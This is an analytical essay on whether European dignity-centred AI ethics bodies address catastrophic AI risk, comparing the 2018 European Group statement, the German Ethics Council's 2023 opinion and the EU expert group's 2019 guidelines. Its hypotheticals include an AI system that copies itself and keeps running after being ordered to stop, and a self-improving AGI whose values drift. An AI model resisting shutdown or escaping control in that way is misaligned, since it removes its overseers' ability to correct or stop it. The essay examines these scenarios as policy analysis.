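# Does dignity-centred European AI ethics include or exclude catastrophic risk?

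## What do dignity-centred AI ethics and catastrophic AI risk mean?

Dignity-centred AI ethics judges AI by whether it respects people's worth and rights and leaves them in charge of their own decisions. Official ethics bodies in continental Europe mostly take this approach. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of a society's basic functions. Whether the European approach can include such risk is open to dispute.

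In the first, a welfare office's software scores an applicant's claim for benefits, a clerk accepts the score without checking it, and the applicant gets a refusal. The German Ethics Council's *Humans and Machines* (2023), an opinion on AI, describes cases of this kind. When software assigns social services, people become the "objects" of its "decisions", while the system behaves as if it were the one deciding. The Council worries that clerks tend to trust a machine's output too readily (automation bias), and that the conversation in which an official finds out what a person needs may disappear. Critics of an Austrian system that predicted people's chances of finding work objected that it put tight budgets ahead of the individual's need for help. Still, each case involves a single decision about one applicant, and the office has the power to reverse it.

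Suppose a company has built an AI system that runs on computers in many places and can copy itself. The company orders it to stop, and it keeps running. Any harm may come through a power grid or a hospital network and fall on millions of people who never dealt with the company. A right to inspect one's file or object to a decision is of little use to them, because nobody has refused a claim of theirs.

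The language of dignity fits the use of AI in a welfare office well, but it does not obviously fit an AI system that has escaped human control. In both cases, it matters whether a person accountable for the outcome still has the power to change it. People disagree about how far this similarity extends.

### Dignity, autonomy and fundamental rights

Human dignity, in this tradition, is the worth each person has as an end. The idea owes most to Immanuel Kant, whose *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) contains the "formula of humanity", the principle that we must always treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" leaves room for using people in ways that respect them. A patient uses a surgeon as a means to health but does the surgeon no wrong, because the surgeon has agreed and the patient respects the surgeon's own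 purposes. Someone who borrows money on a false promise to repay it uses the lender merely as a means, because the lender cannot agree to the real plan without knowing it.

Kant also distinguishes dignity from price. Something with a price can be replaced by something of equal value, but a being with dignity has no equivalent. Therefore, no amount of benefit to others justifies using one person as a tool.

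The idea later moved into constitutional law. Article 1 of the German Basic Law of 1949 opens with the sentence "Human dignity shall be inviolable." It also obliges all state authority to respect and protect dignity. Respecting dignity requires the state to refrain from violating it, while protecting it can require the state to act, including against dangers that others have created. *Human Dignity from an Ethical Perspective* places the German provision alongside the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

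Article 1 of the EU Charter uses almost the same words. The Charter's official explanations, quoted in *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020), add that dignity is both a right in itself and "the real basis of fundamental rights". A committee of the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, has applied the principle directly to AI. In the wording given in *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), people are moral subjects, "not … objects to be algorithmically scored or manipulated". This fits the welfare office more closely than the runaway system.

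Autonomy is the capacity to govern one's actions by principles one has set for oneself. (Engineers use the word differently, for a machine that runs without human involvement.) The German Ethics Council grounds autonomy in human authorship, its term for a person's capacity to originate their actions and answer for them. In its press release on the opinion, the German Ethics Council (2023) said the central question in any ethical assessment of AI is whether using AI expands or diminishes human authorship and the conditions for responsible action.

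Fundamental rights are the rights that a constitution or the EU Charter guarantees. They bind the state and may oblige it to protect people from third parties. The welfare office is part of the state, so the applicant's rights bind it directly. An AI company is usually private, so fundamental rights affect it mainly through the state's duty to protect. The German Ethics Council also stresses that German law never decides what is lawful by weighing consequences alone, because some rights that protect the person hold unconditionally. This principle requires courts and officials to apply Kant's distinction between dignity and price.

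### Who the ethics bodies are

Under *Commission Decision (EU) 2021/156* (2021), the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies advises the European Commission on ethical, societal and fundamental rights questions raised by science and new technologies. The Commission's president appoints up to 15 members after an open call. The group can propose its own subjects, but the responsible Commission department has to agree to them.

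The German Ethics Council advises parliament, government and the public. The 2007 act that set it up gives it 26 members. The president of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, appoints half of them on parliament's proposal and half on the government's. The Council chooses its own topics and also takes requests. Its remit covers research and development, particularly in the life sciences, and the probable consequences for the individual and society.

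France has two national ethics committees. The older one, the CCNE, deals with the life sciences and health, and the President of the Republic names its president (CCNE, *Rapport d’activité 2023-2024*). The other, the CCNE du Numérique (CCNEN), deals with digital technology, including AI. A prime minister's decree created it in May 2024 to succeed a pilot committee that had worked since December 2019 (CCNEN, *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique*, 2024). It can take up questions itself or receive them from the President of the Republic, ministers, universities and some foundations. A second decree appointed its twenty members, who come from fields including research, law, philosophy, health and industry (CCNEN, *Comité consultatif national d’éthique du numérique annonce la nomination de ses membres*, 2025).

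None of these remits rules out catastrophic risk. A cautious lawyer might doubt that "probable consequences for society" in the German act covers an improbable disaster, and the European Group needs the Commission's consent to take up subjects of its own. Otherwise the bodies are free to write about it. The German act doesn't prescribe a dignity-based philosophy either, since it requires members who represent a variety of ethical approaches. The European Group is tied more closely to dignity, because the 2021 decision requires it to give guidance in accordance with the Charter. TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reported that the Group's 2018 statement on AI had already drawn its principles from the EU treaties and the Charter. If catastrophe is missing from what these bodies write, the reason is more likely to be their concepts, their members' interests or the questions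 politicians put to them than their legal mandates.

### Catastrophe, extinction and loss of control

Existential risk is narrower than catastrophic risk, covering only human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would very probably recover. The difference is especially important to longtermists, who believe that effects on the far future are a key moral priority now, because extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing.

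Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system whose operation has serious effects. The damage may be large or small. A company that loses control of a trading program for an hour might lose only money. A catastrophe can also happen without loss of control, for example if a terrorist asks an AI system for help with a pathogen and the system complies. In that case, a human is obviously to blame under any ethics of responsibility. A system that nobody can stop is a harder and more revealing case for the European bodies.

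In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe the existential worry about AI as a fear that power-seeking systems will seize critical infrastructure or control over humanity as a whole. They point out that analysts usually measure a risk by multiplying the loss by its probability. By that measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people counts as eight million expected deaths, which would outweigh almost any harm a welfare office could do. Bareis and colleagues doubt that anyone can supply the probability. A follower of Kant may instead object that the calculation treats persons as quantities to add up.

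### The quarrel between ethics and safety

In the United States and Britain, people who work on the harms AI already does (bias, surveillance, the power of large technology companies) tend to call their field AI ethics, while people who worry about catastrophe tend to call theirs AI safety. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of their most advanced systems for at least six months. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, researchers working on AI's risks to society objected that the letter dwelt on speculative dangers and disregarded damage the industry was already doing. Soon afterwards the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco gathered signatures for a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

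The hostility between the AI ethics and AI safety communities predates the letter. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls a November 2022 talk in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson admitted that only months earlier he had thought the two terms meant more or less the same thing. He had since learned that the communities "despise each other".

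Very little of the research literature shows open conflict between AI ethics and AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety research. They had a language model score each paper on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. They found that 95.4% of the papers did not engage with the other field, while 59 papers tried to bridge the two fields and 32 were openly confrontational. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps a network of more than 6,000 papers and finds much the same separation, with each field connected mostly to itself.

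These counts cover international research, so they cannot settle any question about Europe's ethics bodies. They do suggest that a lack of open disagreement is weak evidence of agreement, since most people on either side of this divide do not mention the other side.

### Two claims about Europe

The exclusion claim is that Europe's dignity-centred bodies avoid rival camps because their framework has no place for catastrophic risk. The integration claim is that the framework's own ideas of responsibility and control can cover such risk.

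No author appears to defend either claim outright in print. Both are reconstructions from the bodies' documents and from works that come close.

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), Thilo Hagendorff's comparison of AI ethics guidelines, comes closest to supporting the exclusion claim. It found that the guidelines' "most striking" omission was existential threats, which none of them discussed, although writers elsewhere had done so thoroughly. Together with the emphasis on people as objects of automated decisions, this omission suggests an ethics concerned mainly with how institutions such as welfare offices treat individuals. But Hagendorff's sample included guidelines from technology companies and professional associations as well as public bodies. If Google's principles also left out extinction, a focus on human dignity can hardly be the whole reason for the omission.

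European institutions were also aware of the subject. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, listed superintelligence among eleven areas of concern about AI, according to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021). The Federation of German Scientists' *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) concentrated on general or strong AI and had a separate section on long-term problems. These examples contradict the broad claim that continental Europe never considered the matter, but not the narrower claim that dignity-centred AI ethics excludes it, because neither organisation is an ethics body of the kind at issue here.

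The closest argument to the integration claim comes from law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the human right to life, including its European version, to the danger that AI could cause human extinction, and argues that states have an international obligation to regulate. It therefore supports the view that rights can apply to catastrophic risk, though it also observes that the main European statute, the EU's AI Act, does not directly address the danger of extinction. The integration claim also draws on a German Ethics Council recommendation, not explicitly limited to settings such as welfare offices, that the use of AI must not come at the expense of effective options to control it.

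The two claims conflict less directly than they seem to. "Has no place in the framework" might mean that the bodies do not discuss catastrophe, or that their concepts could not describe one. On the factual reading, both claims can be true if the bodies left out something they had the means to include. Only the conceptual reading contradicts the integration claim. Even if catastrophe is absent, the exclusion claim still needs some reason to think that its absence is what prevents conflict.

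Three questions, put to each body, help to keep these readings apart:

1. Does the body name catastrophic risk, in whatever vocabulary it prefers?
2. Can its concepts describe such a risk, including the case of a system that nobody can stop?
3. Does the risk affect what the body recommends?

The answers can differ for the same document. A document that mentions extinction in one sentence may then recommend exactly what it would have recommended anyway, so the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the third is no. A document that never mentions catastrophe may still contain an idea of control broad enough to cover one. The third question is the most demanding, and a fair test is whether any recommendation would change if catastrophe were deleted from the document. The deletion would not affect a rule that a human official must take responsibility for each benefits decision,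 but it would remove much of the reason for a rule that nobody may train a system they cannot shut down.

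## What have European ethics bodies written about catastrophic AI risk?

The European Group on Ethics and the German Ethics Council have each published a general text on AI, and neither text treats catastrophic risk as a subject of its own. In 2018 the European Group wrote about safety, precaution and the power to switch systems off, without mentioning extinction or superintelligence. In 2023 the German Ethics Council mentioned superintelligence and set it aside in the same sentence, then spent several pages on misuse, dependence and choices that are hard to undo. These two documents don't represent every national council in Europe, but they come from the EU's own ethics body and one of its best-known national counterparts, and they are detailed enough to show which concerns each body recognised and how it handled them.

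### The European Group on Ethics in 2018

All fifteen members of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies adopted its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* in March 2018. The statement covers machine learning, robots and software that work with little human direction. The first moral questions it raises are how to make a world of interconnected AI devices safe and how to gauge the risks.

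The Group noticed some of the developments that worry people who fear a loss of control. It reported that Google Brain, a research team at Google, was allegedly developing AI that built AI better and faster than humans could, and that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached world-champion level at chess in four hours. It added that many such systems enter the world unsupervised and may do things that their designers and owners did not foresee. The Group was less concerned with where this might lead than with two problems that could arise in a welfare office: nobody can scrutinise how these systems reach their results, and errors in old training data become fixed in them.

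The Group described the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 from the Future of Life Institute, as one of the leading initiatives for responsible AI. One of those principles is to plan against catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. The Group almost certainly knew of this principle, but none of the nine it then proposed corresponds to it, and the Group gave no reason for the omission.

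The Group complained that the debate about self-driving cars had shrunk to trolley problems, thought experiments in which every available choice leads to deaths. It wrote that this framing invites "a calculating approach" and reduces human affairs to a count of lives lost and saved. The Group would probably also distrust the expected-deaths argument about extinction. But it said it would rather ask which earlier design decisions had led to the dilemma, and people who worry about loss of control ask much the same question, because developers make the choices that matter long before a system ignores an order to stop.

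Four of the nine principles come close to catastrophic risk:

- **Autonomy.** People must be able to choose whether, when and how they delegate decisions to machines. Systems therefore have to be transparent and predictable, or users could not intervene or terminate them when they thought this morally necessary.
- **Responsibility.** The Group called misuse a major challenge and a precautionary approach crucial. Applications should not pose unacceptable risks of harm to human beings.
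- **Safety.** Developers should test systems strictly before release. They should also pay attention to weapons and to dual use, meaning that the same technology can serve peaceful and harmful ends. The Group named cybersecurity, finance, infrastructure and armed conflict.
- **Sustainability.** AI must be in line with the human responsibility to secure the basic preconditions for life on Earth, "continued prospering for mankind" and a good environment for future generations.

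The sustainability principle has the widest wording. It covers mankind's continued prospering, which extinction would end, so a defender of the integration claim could argue that the Group had already covered existential risk. The next sentence of the statement weakens that argument, because there the Group calls for policies that prioritise environmental protection and doesn't mention AI systems that escape control.

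The autonomy principle supports the integration claim better. If a company orders its system to stop and the system continues, the company has lost the power that the Group wanted users to keep. However, the Group seems to have expected transparency and predictability to be enough to preserve that power. It did not discuss a system that people understand fairly well but cannot switch off.

The Group recommended that the European Commission start a process towards a common, internationally recognised ethical and legal framework for AI. One of its reasons was "ethics shopping", in which companies move their development to regions with lower standards. This argument is stronger when the harm could be catastrophic, since a disaster that began in a country with weak rules would spread beyond it, but the Group never applied the argument to catastrophic risk.

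A second German body, the federal government's Data Ethics Commission, reported in October 2019. Christiane Woopen co-chaired it after leading the European Group through its statement. The commission proposed sorting algorithmic systems into five levels by their potential for harm, with a complete or partial ban on those whose potential for harm was untenable. Whatever examples the commission had in mind, the top level could include a system capable of causing a catastrophe.

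### Why the German Council chose four fields

In October 2020 the president of the Bundestag asked the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) for a multidisciplinary opinion on the ethics of the relationship between humans and machines, to supplement two parliamentary inquiries, one of them on AI. Deutscher Ethikrat's *Mensch und Maschine* (2023), the full German text of the opinion, records that work started with a public hearing of experts in February 2021. The project was nearly finished when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but the Council still included it.

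The request could have covered almost any question about AI, but the Council limited itself to medicine, schools, public communication and public administration. It reasoned that it had to look closely at how people use AI in a particular setting to see the opportunities and dangers. It also wanted contrasting cases, which ranged from social media, where algorithms already affected every user, to German schools, where AI was still the exception. All four fields involve large inequalities of power, such as those between teacher and pupil or official and applicant.

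This is a sensible way to study AI that people already use, but a poor way to find catastrophic risks, because a danger that has never occurred has no setting to examine. The four fields also leave out the companies that train the most capable systems, the armed forces and biological research, although healthcare includes medical research. The Council selected fields that AI had already changed a great deal or might change in the near future, which again favours familiar problems.

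None of this follows from human dignity. The Council could have added the development of advanced AI as a fifth field and asked its usual question about human authorship. Its choice of fields is therefore weak evidence that dignity-centred ethics excludes catastrophic risk. The choice reflects a preference for concrete cases more than the limits of the Council's concepts.

After the four fields come ten topics that cut across all of them:

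1. the expansion and reduction of people's options for action
2. knowledge produced by AI, and how to handle its predictions
3. the danger to individuals from statistical sorting
4. the loss of human skills
5. privacy and autonomy against surveillance
6. control over data, and its use for the common good
7. critical infrastructure, dependence and resilience
8. path dependence, secondary use and misuse
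9. bias and discrimination
10. transparency, control and responsibility

Many of the topics on this list could apply to a welfare office's use of AI. Topics 4, 7 and 8 are broader because they concern what happens to a whole society once it has handed important tasks to machines.

### How the Council set superintelligence aside

The Deutscher Ethikrat (German Ethics Council) distinguishes three kinds of AI. Narrow AI performs specific tasks, such as reading X-rays. Broad AI works across several areas, and the Council regarded language models as a step towards it. Strong AI would go beyond even a perfect simulation of human thought and have mental states, insight and emotions of its own.

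The Council notes that people have recently also used the terms "Artificial General Intelligence" and "Super-Intelligence", mainly in connection with transhumanism and the singularity. It writes that these terms will play no role in what follows. In footnotes, it defines transhumanism as the view that people should use digital technology to overcome the limits of human existence, for instance by living on as a software copy of their own brain. It describes the singularity as a possible future point from which AI would surpass human intelligence in every respect and could go on developing itself without control.

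The second footnote describes something very close to loss of control as defined earlier, so the Council knew of the scenario. It said it would write about something else, without arguing that the scenario was impossible, too improbable to matter, or outside ethics. This may be because it had grouped superintelligence with digital immortality. Readers who see the two together are likely to dismiss both as fantasy, and perhaps some Council members did too.

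The three definitions also leave a gap around very capable broad AI. The Council defines strong AI as having an inner life, and it associates the hopes and worries of the public debate with strong AI. But a system that could break into power stations or design a pathogen would be dangerous because of its abilities, whether or not it felt anything. The Council would call such a system broad AI, and the text discusses the dangers of very capable broad AI much less.

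In March 2023 the Council thought that generally intelligent behaviour was still far off and would also require a humanoid robot. This view may have made the gap look harmless. Requiring a robot makes sense if general intelligence means doing everything a person does, including moving around a room, but it matters little for catastrophic risk because software can do a great deal of damage through a network. The Council's forecast was based on GPT-3 and the first version of ChatGPT, which makes it a weak guide to the systems of late 2026.

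Alena Buyx, who chaired the Council at the time, was firmer than the Council's opinion. In her opening remarks at the launch, *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“*, Buyx (2023) asked whether there could be a strong, independent machine intelligence equal to the human kind, and whether future machines could act with intentions in the full sense. Her short answer was no. In the opinion, most members believed that no technical progress could remove the basic difference between humans and machines, but a minority would vouch for it only at the present stage of technology and in the near future. That minority left open whether machines could match people later.

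A passage on liability also touches on loss of control. The Deutscher Ethikrat mentions a "so far theoretical" debate about machines that act so independently that it seems wrong to make their developers or users pay for the damage. Victims might then go without compensation. One legal answer would be to assign money or insurance to the machine itself. This works when a delivery robot injures a pedestrian, but not when a disaster leaves few survivors to claim compensation. Even in a smaller catastrophe, compensation arrives after the deaths that a safety rule should have prevented.

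### "Excessive fears" and the word "existential"

One sentence in the English summary looks like a rejection of catastrophic risk. The German Ethics Council writes that people sometimes link AI to excessive hopes and sometimes to "excessive fears". The German text has "fehlgeleiteten Befürchtungen", which means misguided or misdirected fears. This differs slightly from "excessive", because a misdirected fear has the wrong object rather than being too strong for the right one.

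The Council doesn't specify the fears in either version. The next sentence in the German version is about debates over strong AI, in which some people suggest that machines could have a moral status similar or equal to that of humans. The Council gives the discussion of "human rights for robots" as an example. It is criticising the habit of treating machines as persons in this passage, and someone can expect AI to cause a catastrophe without sharing that habit.

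It would therefore be a stretch to quote the phrase as the Council's verdict on extinction. But the phrase isn't neutral, since someone who saw "AI" and "misguided fears" in one sentence in a German newspaper in early 2023 might well have thought of machines taking over. It is probably best read as a mild dismissal, without argument, of fears that the Council never identified.

The summary uses the word "existential" in its section on public administration, where it refers to people's livelihoods. The German Ethics Council describes a worst case in which only an automated process remains, reaching "potentially existential conclusions for those concerned" while nobody can detect its errors any longer. The German word *existenziell* often has this meaning, and here the people concerned might lose their benefits. A researcher relying on a word search could mistake the passage for a reference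 to human extinction.

### Dependence, lock-in and misuse

Topic 7 comes closest to describing how a catastrophe might happen. The Deutscher Ethikrat starts with infrastructure, meaning systems such as electricity grids that society needs to function. Operators increasingly monitor and control these systems over the internet, and digital services have themselves become infrastructure, as commercial platforms have for public debate. People arrange their lives around the infrastructure they have, and after a while they can't easily leave it. When Elon Musk took over Twitter, dissatisfied users found no equivalent, because much of its value lay in the other people who used it.

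AI makes such dependence harder to manage. Once automated systems help run a grid, society relies on something that nobody fully understands. People get used to it and stop questioning what it does, and switching to an alternative becomes difficult or impossible. The internet also joins separate infrastructures into what the Council calls a "mega-infrastructure", so a hacking attack or technical failure can spread much further than before.

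On this account, opaque control, habit, lock-in and close connections between systems could together produce a disaster that no one can stop in time, even if no machine has intentions. Yet the Council describes the damage from a failure as large losses to the economy as a whole and does not discuss deaths.

In 2011 the Bundestag published a study by its technology assessment office of a long power cut across several federal states. The study found that within days the authorities could no longer guarantee essential supplies, and that the collapse of society could hardly be prevented. Armin Grunwald, who headed that office, was a member of the German Ethics Council when it wrote its opinion on AI. The study is evidence that German advisory bodies can describe catastrophic risks explicitly, though it doesn't assess how likely AI is to cause such a failure.

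The remedies in topic 7 are modest by comparison. The German Ethics Council recommends better protection for critical digital infrastructure, alternatives that people can switch to without losing much, and easy interoperability between systems. It warns against one-sided dependence that leaves society open to attack in a crisis. Spare capacity and a manual fallback would help in a catastrophe as well as in a minor failure. Interoperability is less certain to help. It protects customers against a monopolist, but it doesn't stop faults from spreading between connected systems and might even help them spread.

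Topic 8 deals with path dependence, where early decisions have lasting effects and become hard to reverse even when circumstances change. Technologies also tend to spread beyond their original purpose, and the Council observes that with machine learning, use is increasingly difficult to tell from misuse. It therefore wants developers to consider long-term effects and dual use explicitly when planning, including effects outside any single field, although these are harder to predict.

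A terrorist who asks an AI system for help with a pathogen clearly falls under this heading, but the recommendation was written with a different kind of case in mind. The Council thinks standards should be especially high where a technology is particularly invasive, and its example is a decision by a public authority that citizens cannot avoid. Severity here depends on how deeply a system intrudes on a person, not on how many people it might kill.

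The Council also suggests that open source methods may be a good way to ensure and verify high standards. This is surely right for software that assesses benefit claims, since outsiders can then look for errors. But if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, publishing everything would give that person the model as well as letting outsiders check it. If the Council had been thinking of mass death, it would at least have had to qualify the suggestion.

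The Deutscher Ethikrat's clearest passage about irreversible harm is in Topic 4, on the loss of skills. If people delegate too much, they may come to see themselves as passive. The Council warns that society could gradually cross "tipping points" of this kind and be unable to intervene effectively afterwards. It recommends careful observation for now, and says countermeasures appear necessary once the risk has gone from a conceivable possibility to a relevant factor.

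This rule is reasonable for a slow decline in skills, which schools and employers can watch for over years. It works badly for a sudden catastrophe, where the first solid evidence may be the event itself. The European Group's precautionary approach suits that case better because it lets people act before the evidence is complete. The two bodies share a commitment to dignity but differ over how much evidence justifies action, and that difference probably matters more in practice for catastrophic risk than anything either of them wrote about the human person.

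| Subject | European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, 2018 | Deutscher Ethikrat, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No mention | No mention in the ten cross-cutting recommendations |
| Superintelligence | No mention | One mention, then set aside |
| General AI | No mention | Discussed, and judged to be far off |
| Loss of control | Users must be able to terminate systems | A footnote on uncontrolled self-development, and a general demand for effective control |
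| Irreversible harm | Duties to future generations, tied to the environment | Tipping points and path dependence |
| Misuse | Dual use and weapons | Dual use and secondary use |
| Infrastructure failure | Named as an area of dual use | A topic of its own |

The deletion test proposed earlier shows that the Council could have cut the sentence on superintelligence and the footnote on uncontrolled self-development from the German opinion without changing any of the ten cross-cutting recommendations. The European Group's statement doesn't mention catastrophe. But its demands for precaution, testing before release and the power to terminate systems would still apply to a catastrophic system, and they are the best support in either document for the integration claim.

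### Date, mandate and later work

The German Council published its opinion on 20 March 2023. The open letter asking for a pause in AI training came two days later and the statement on extinction risk came at the end of May, so the opinion can't have been a rejection of either. The Council also wrote before newspapers and parliaments routinely discussed extinction, when it was easier to leave such questions to enthusiasts.

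But the date only partly explains the omission. The debate about superintelligence was already years old, and the Council knew of it, as its footnote on the singularity shows. The mandate doesn't explain much either, because the Bundestag president's request was so general. That leaves a deliberate choice of scope, for which the Council gave no argument. The same goes for the European Group, except that it never mentioned the subject.

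These documents contain no clear rejection of catastrophic risk, such as a claim that it is too speculative to guide policy, which others could examine and dispute. The closest is the remark about excessive or misguided fears, which is too vague to count as a rejection.

In March 2024 the Council published an opinion on climate justice, which covered what people alive now owe to later generations. The Council is evidently willing to discuss large-scale, long-term harm, at least when scientists broadly agree on the cause. In June 2026 it returned to digital technology with an opinion on children in the digital world, a subject close to the 2023 topics of schools and social media.

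In November 2026 the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn was appointed to the Council. Misselhorn works on machine ethics, the study of whether and how people should build machines that take moral considerations into account. One new member does not set the Council's agenda, and machine ethics is a different field from catastrophic risk. However, warnings about catastrophic risk have already been published, so the Council could not cite their timing as a reason to leave the subject out of its next opinion on AI.

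## What happened to long-term risks in the EU's 2019 AI ethics guidelines?

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, kept long-term risks in its 2019 ethics guidelines but cut the discussion to a short paragraph and a footnote. In its December 2018 draft, the group had named artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could learn any intellectual task a person can, and explained how such a machine might stop sharing human values as it improved itself.

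The standing councils had left out long-term risks without giving an argument. The expert group argued about them until its last meeting, and people close to the drafting have published accounts that don't fully agree. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, wrote one, and the lawyer Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group's work for the Commission, wrote another. A third, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Häggström, 2019), is by an outsider who tried to help Metzinger with the text.

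### Metzinger's proposal for a global charter

On 19 October 2017 Metzinger, who works on consciousness at the University of Mainz, gave a lecture at the European Parliament that he developed into a proposal for a global AI charter. The Parliament's technology assessment committee published it in March 2018 with three other chapters from the same seminar. In one of them, Häggström explained why the wrong kind of AI breakthrough could threaten humanity's existence. The computer scientist Peter Bentley wrote another, having told the seminar that it was "entirely irrational to even conceive" that superhuman AI would emerge. Häggström replied on his blog that AI experts were deeply divided on the question, and that building current systems doesn't make someone good at predicting future ones. The expert group had much the same disagreement a year later.

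Metzinger's *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*, a later and longer version of the lecture, makes fifteen recommendations. He wants the EU to write its own charter and press for a worldwide one, to prevent what the European Group called "ethics shopping". He also wants the EU to ban research into offensive autonomous weapons within its borders. As these weapons react faster, it comes to seem reasonable to let them make more of the decisions, and a war could then escalate through machine decisions alone.

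Metzinger also asks when researchers should abandon a line of work. One of his examples is work that might set off an explosive evolution of self-improving systems that are not reliably aligned with human values. He compares it with experiments to make influenza viruses more infectious, which virologists once paused voluntarily. He also proposes a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it, because a conscious machine might suffer and rapid copying could multiply its suffering on a vast scale.

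Metzinger's main concerns are suffering and how to act when nobody knows the odds, and he does not start from human dignity. He ends with a principle from the Effective Altruism Foundation in Berlin that expensive precautions can be justified even against improbable dangers if enough is at stake. This is close to the calculating approach that the European Group on Ethics disliked in debates about self-driving cars. But Metzinger considers the risk of artificial suffering incalculable and concludes that it is wrong to take it at all, so this prohibition does not depend on an estimate of probability.

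### What the draft contained

The Commission set up the expert group in June 2018 with 52 members from universities, companies, trade unions and consumer organisations. Metzinger represented the European University Association. The group's first job was to write voluntary guidelines for people who build or use AI.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) starts from the rights in the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. It derives five ethical principles from these rights, and ten practical requirements from the principles. Respect for human dignity comes first in its list of rights, and is said to require AI that protects people's physical and moral integrity and the satisfaction of their essential needs. A catastrophe would violate all of this on an enormous scale, so the draft's definition of dignity gave no reason to leave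 catastrophe out.

The draft also had a section on five "critical concerns": identification without consent, AI that hides that it is a machine, state scoring of citizens, lethal autonomous weapons, and "potential longer-term concerns". The members warned that this part had been "highly controversial" among them and asked the public for its views.

They reasoned that all existing AI worked only in specific domains and needed skilled people to set its targets. Looking further ahead, one could identify dangers that were speculative and perhaps very improbable, but that might do very great harm. A sensible assessment of risk would keep such dangers in view and spend money on reducing the uncertainty about them. The draft gave three examples, each with a footnote:

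- **Artificial consciousness** could create large amounts of suffering in machines, and some machines might then need rights.
- **Artificial moral agents**, systems that reach moral judgements by themselves and act on them, could make it hard to keep responsibility in human hands and could threaten people's self-determination.
- **Unsupervised, self-improving AGI** could build ever more powerful successors. Even if its designers had carefully given it human values, nobody could be sure that those values would survive the process.

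The AGI example clearly involves a possible loss of control. But the group did not mention mass death or extinction in any of the three examples, and machine suffering is a different kind of disaster from the collapse of a society. The draft is therefore evidence that a rights-based body discussed loss of control, but only indirect evidence that it discussed catastrophe.

The objection to artificial moral agents best fits the integration claim, because the group made it entirely in terms of responsibility and autonomy. It resembles the German Ethics Council's later worry about human authorship. In the AGI footnote, by contrast, the members referred to safety conditions and "the ethics of risk", a phrase much closer to Metzinger's charter, and did not mention rights or dignity.

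Metzinger probably had a large part in this section. The charter and the draft share unusual expressions such as "epistemic indeterminacy", which here means that nobody can yet know whether a danger is real. Another part of the draft contains a sentence on the limits of ethics codes that Metzinger and Michael Madary had published almost word for word in 2016. Catastrophic risk seems to have entered the process partly because one member, Metzinger, brought it from outside the dignity tradition.

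### What survived in the final text

The group published its final guidelines on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 public comments. The guidelines still included the longer-term concerns, near the end, but in a quite different form.

| | December 2018 draft | April 2019 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the main text | Artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, self-improving AGI | None |
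| Footnotes on the examples | A separate explanation of each | One list, which also includes superintelligence and transformative AI, with the remark that many people find these unrealistic |
| How AGI might go wrong | Its values could change as it improves itself | No explanation |
| What to do | Keep the concerns in view and invest in reducing uncertainty | Keep the concerns in view and assess them regularly |

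The final version lists more examples than the draft, adding "superintelligence" and "transformative AI" (AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did), but it doesn't explain why people worried about them. The call for regular assessments is arguably more practical than the vague call for investment, although the group did not name anyone to carry them out.

Little else in either version depended on the paragraph about long-term concerns. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), its official page on the final text, lists seven requirements, including human oversight, robustness and accountability. The group could have deleted the paragraph without changing any of them. One requirement says that AI should benefit future generations, but the explanation concerns sustainability and the environment, much as in the European Group's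 statement a year earlier.

Lethal autonomous weapons remained among the critical concerns. In the draft, the group had warned that these weapons could lead to an uncontrollable arms race and to military situations in which people give up nearly all control, and had insisted that human beings must remain responsible for all casualties. So the group was willing to apply the idea of responsibility to very large-scale harm, at least where states were already developing the technology and the European Parliament had already called for binding rules.

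### The red lines and the charge of ethics washing

Metzinger attacked the guidelines in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* on the day they came out. In the extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and complained that they ignored long-term risks. Ethics washing means talking about ethics to look responsible while avoiding binding rules. Metzinger thought "trustworthy AI" was a story for developing future markets, and that ethics debates decorated an investment strategy.

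Metzinger's article also described how the group lost its "red lines", the things nobody should do with AI in Europe. He had worked on them with Urs Bergmann, a machine learning expert at the online retailer Zalando. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand and control. According to Metzinger, the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, formerly of Nokia, gently asked whether the group could remove the word "non-negotiable". Industry representatives and other members who wanted a "positive vision" then insisted on removing the term "red lines" as well. Metzinger wrote that the group dropped three of the lines and weakened the rest.

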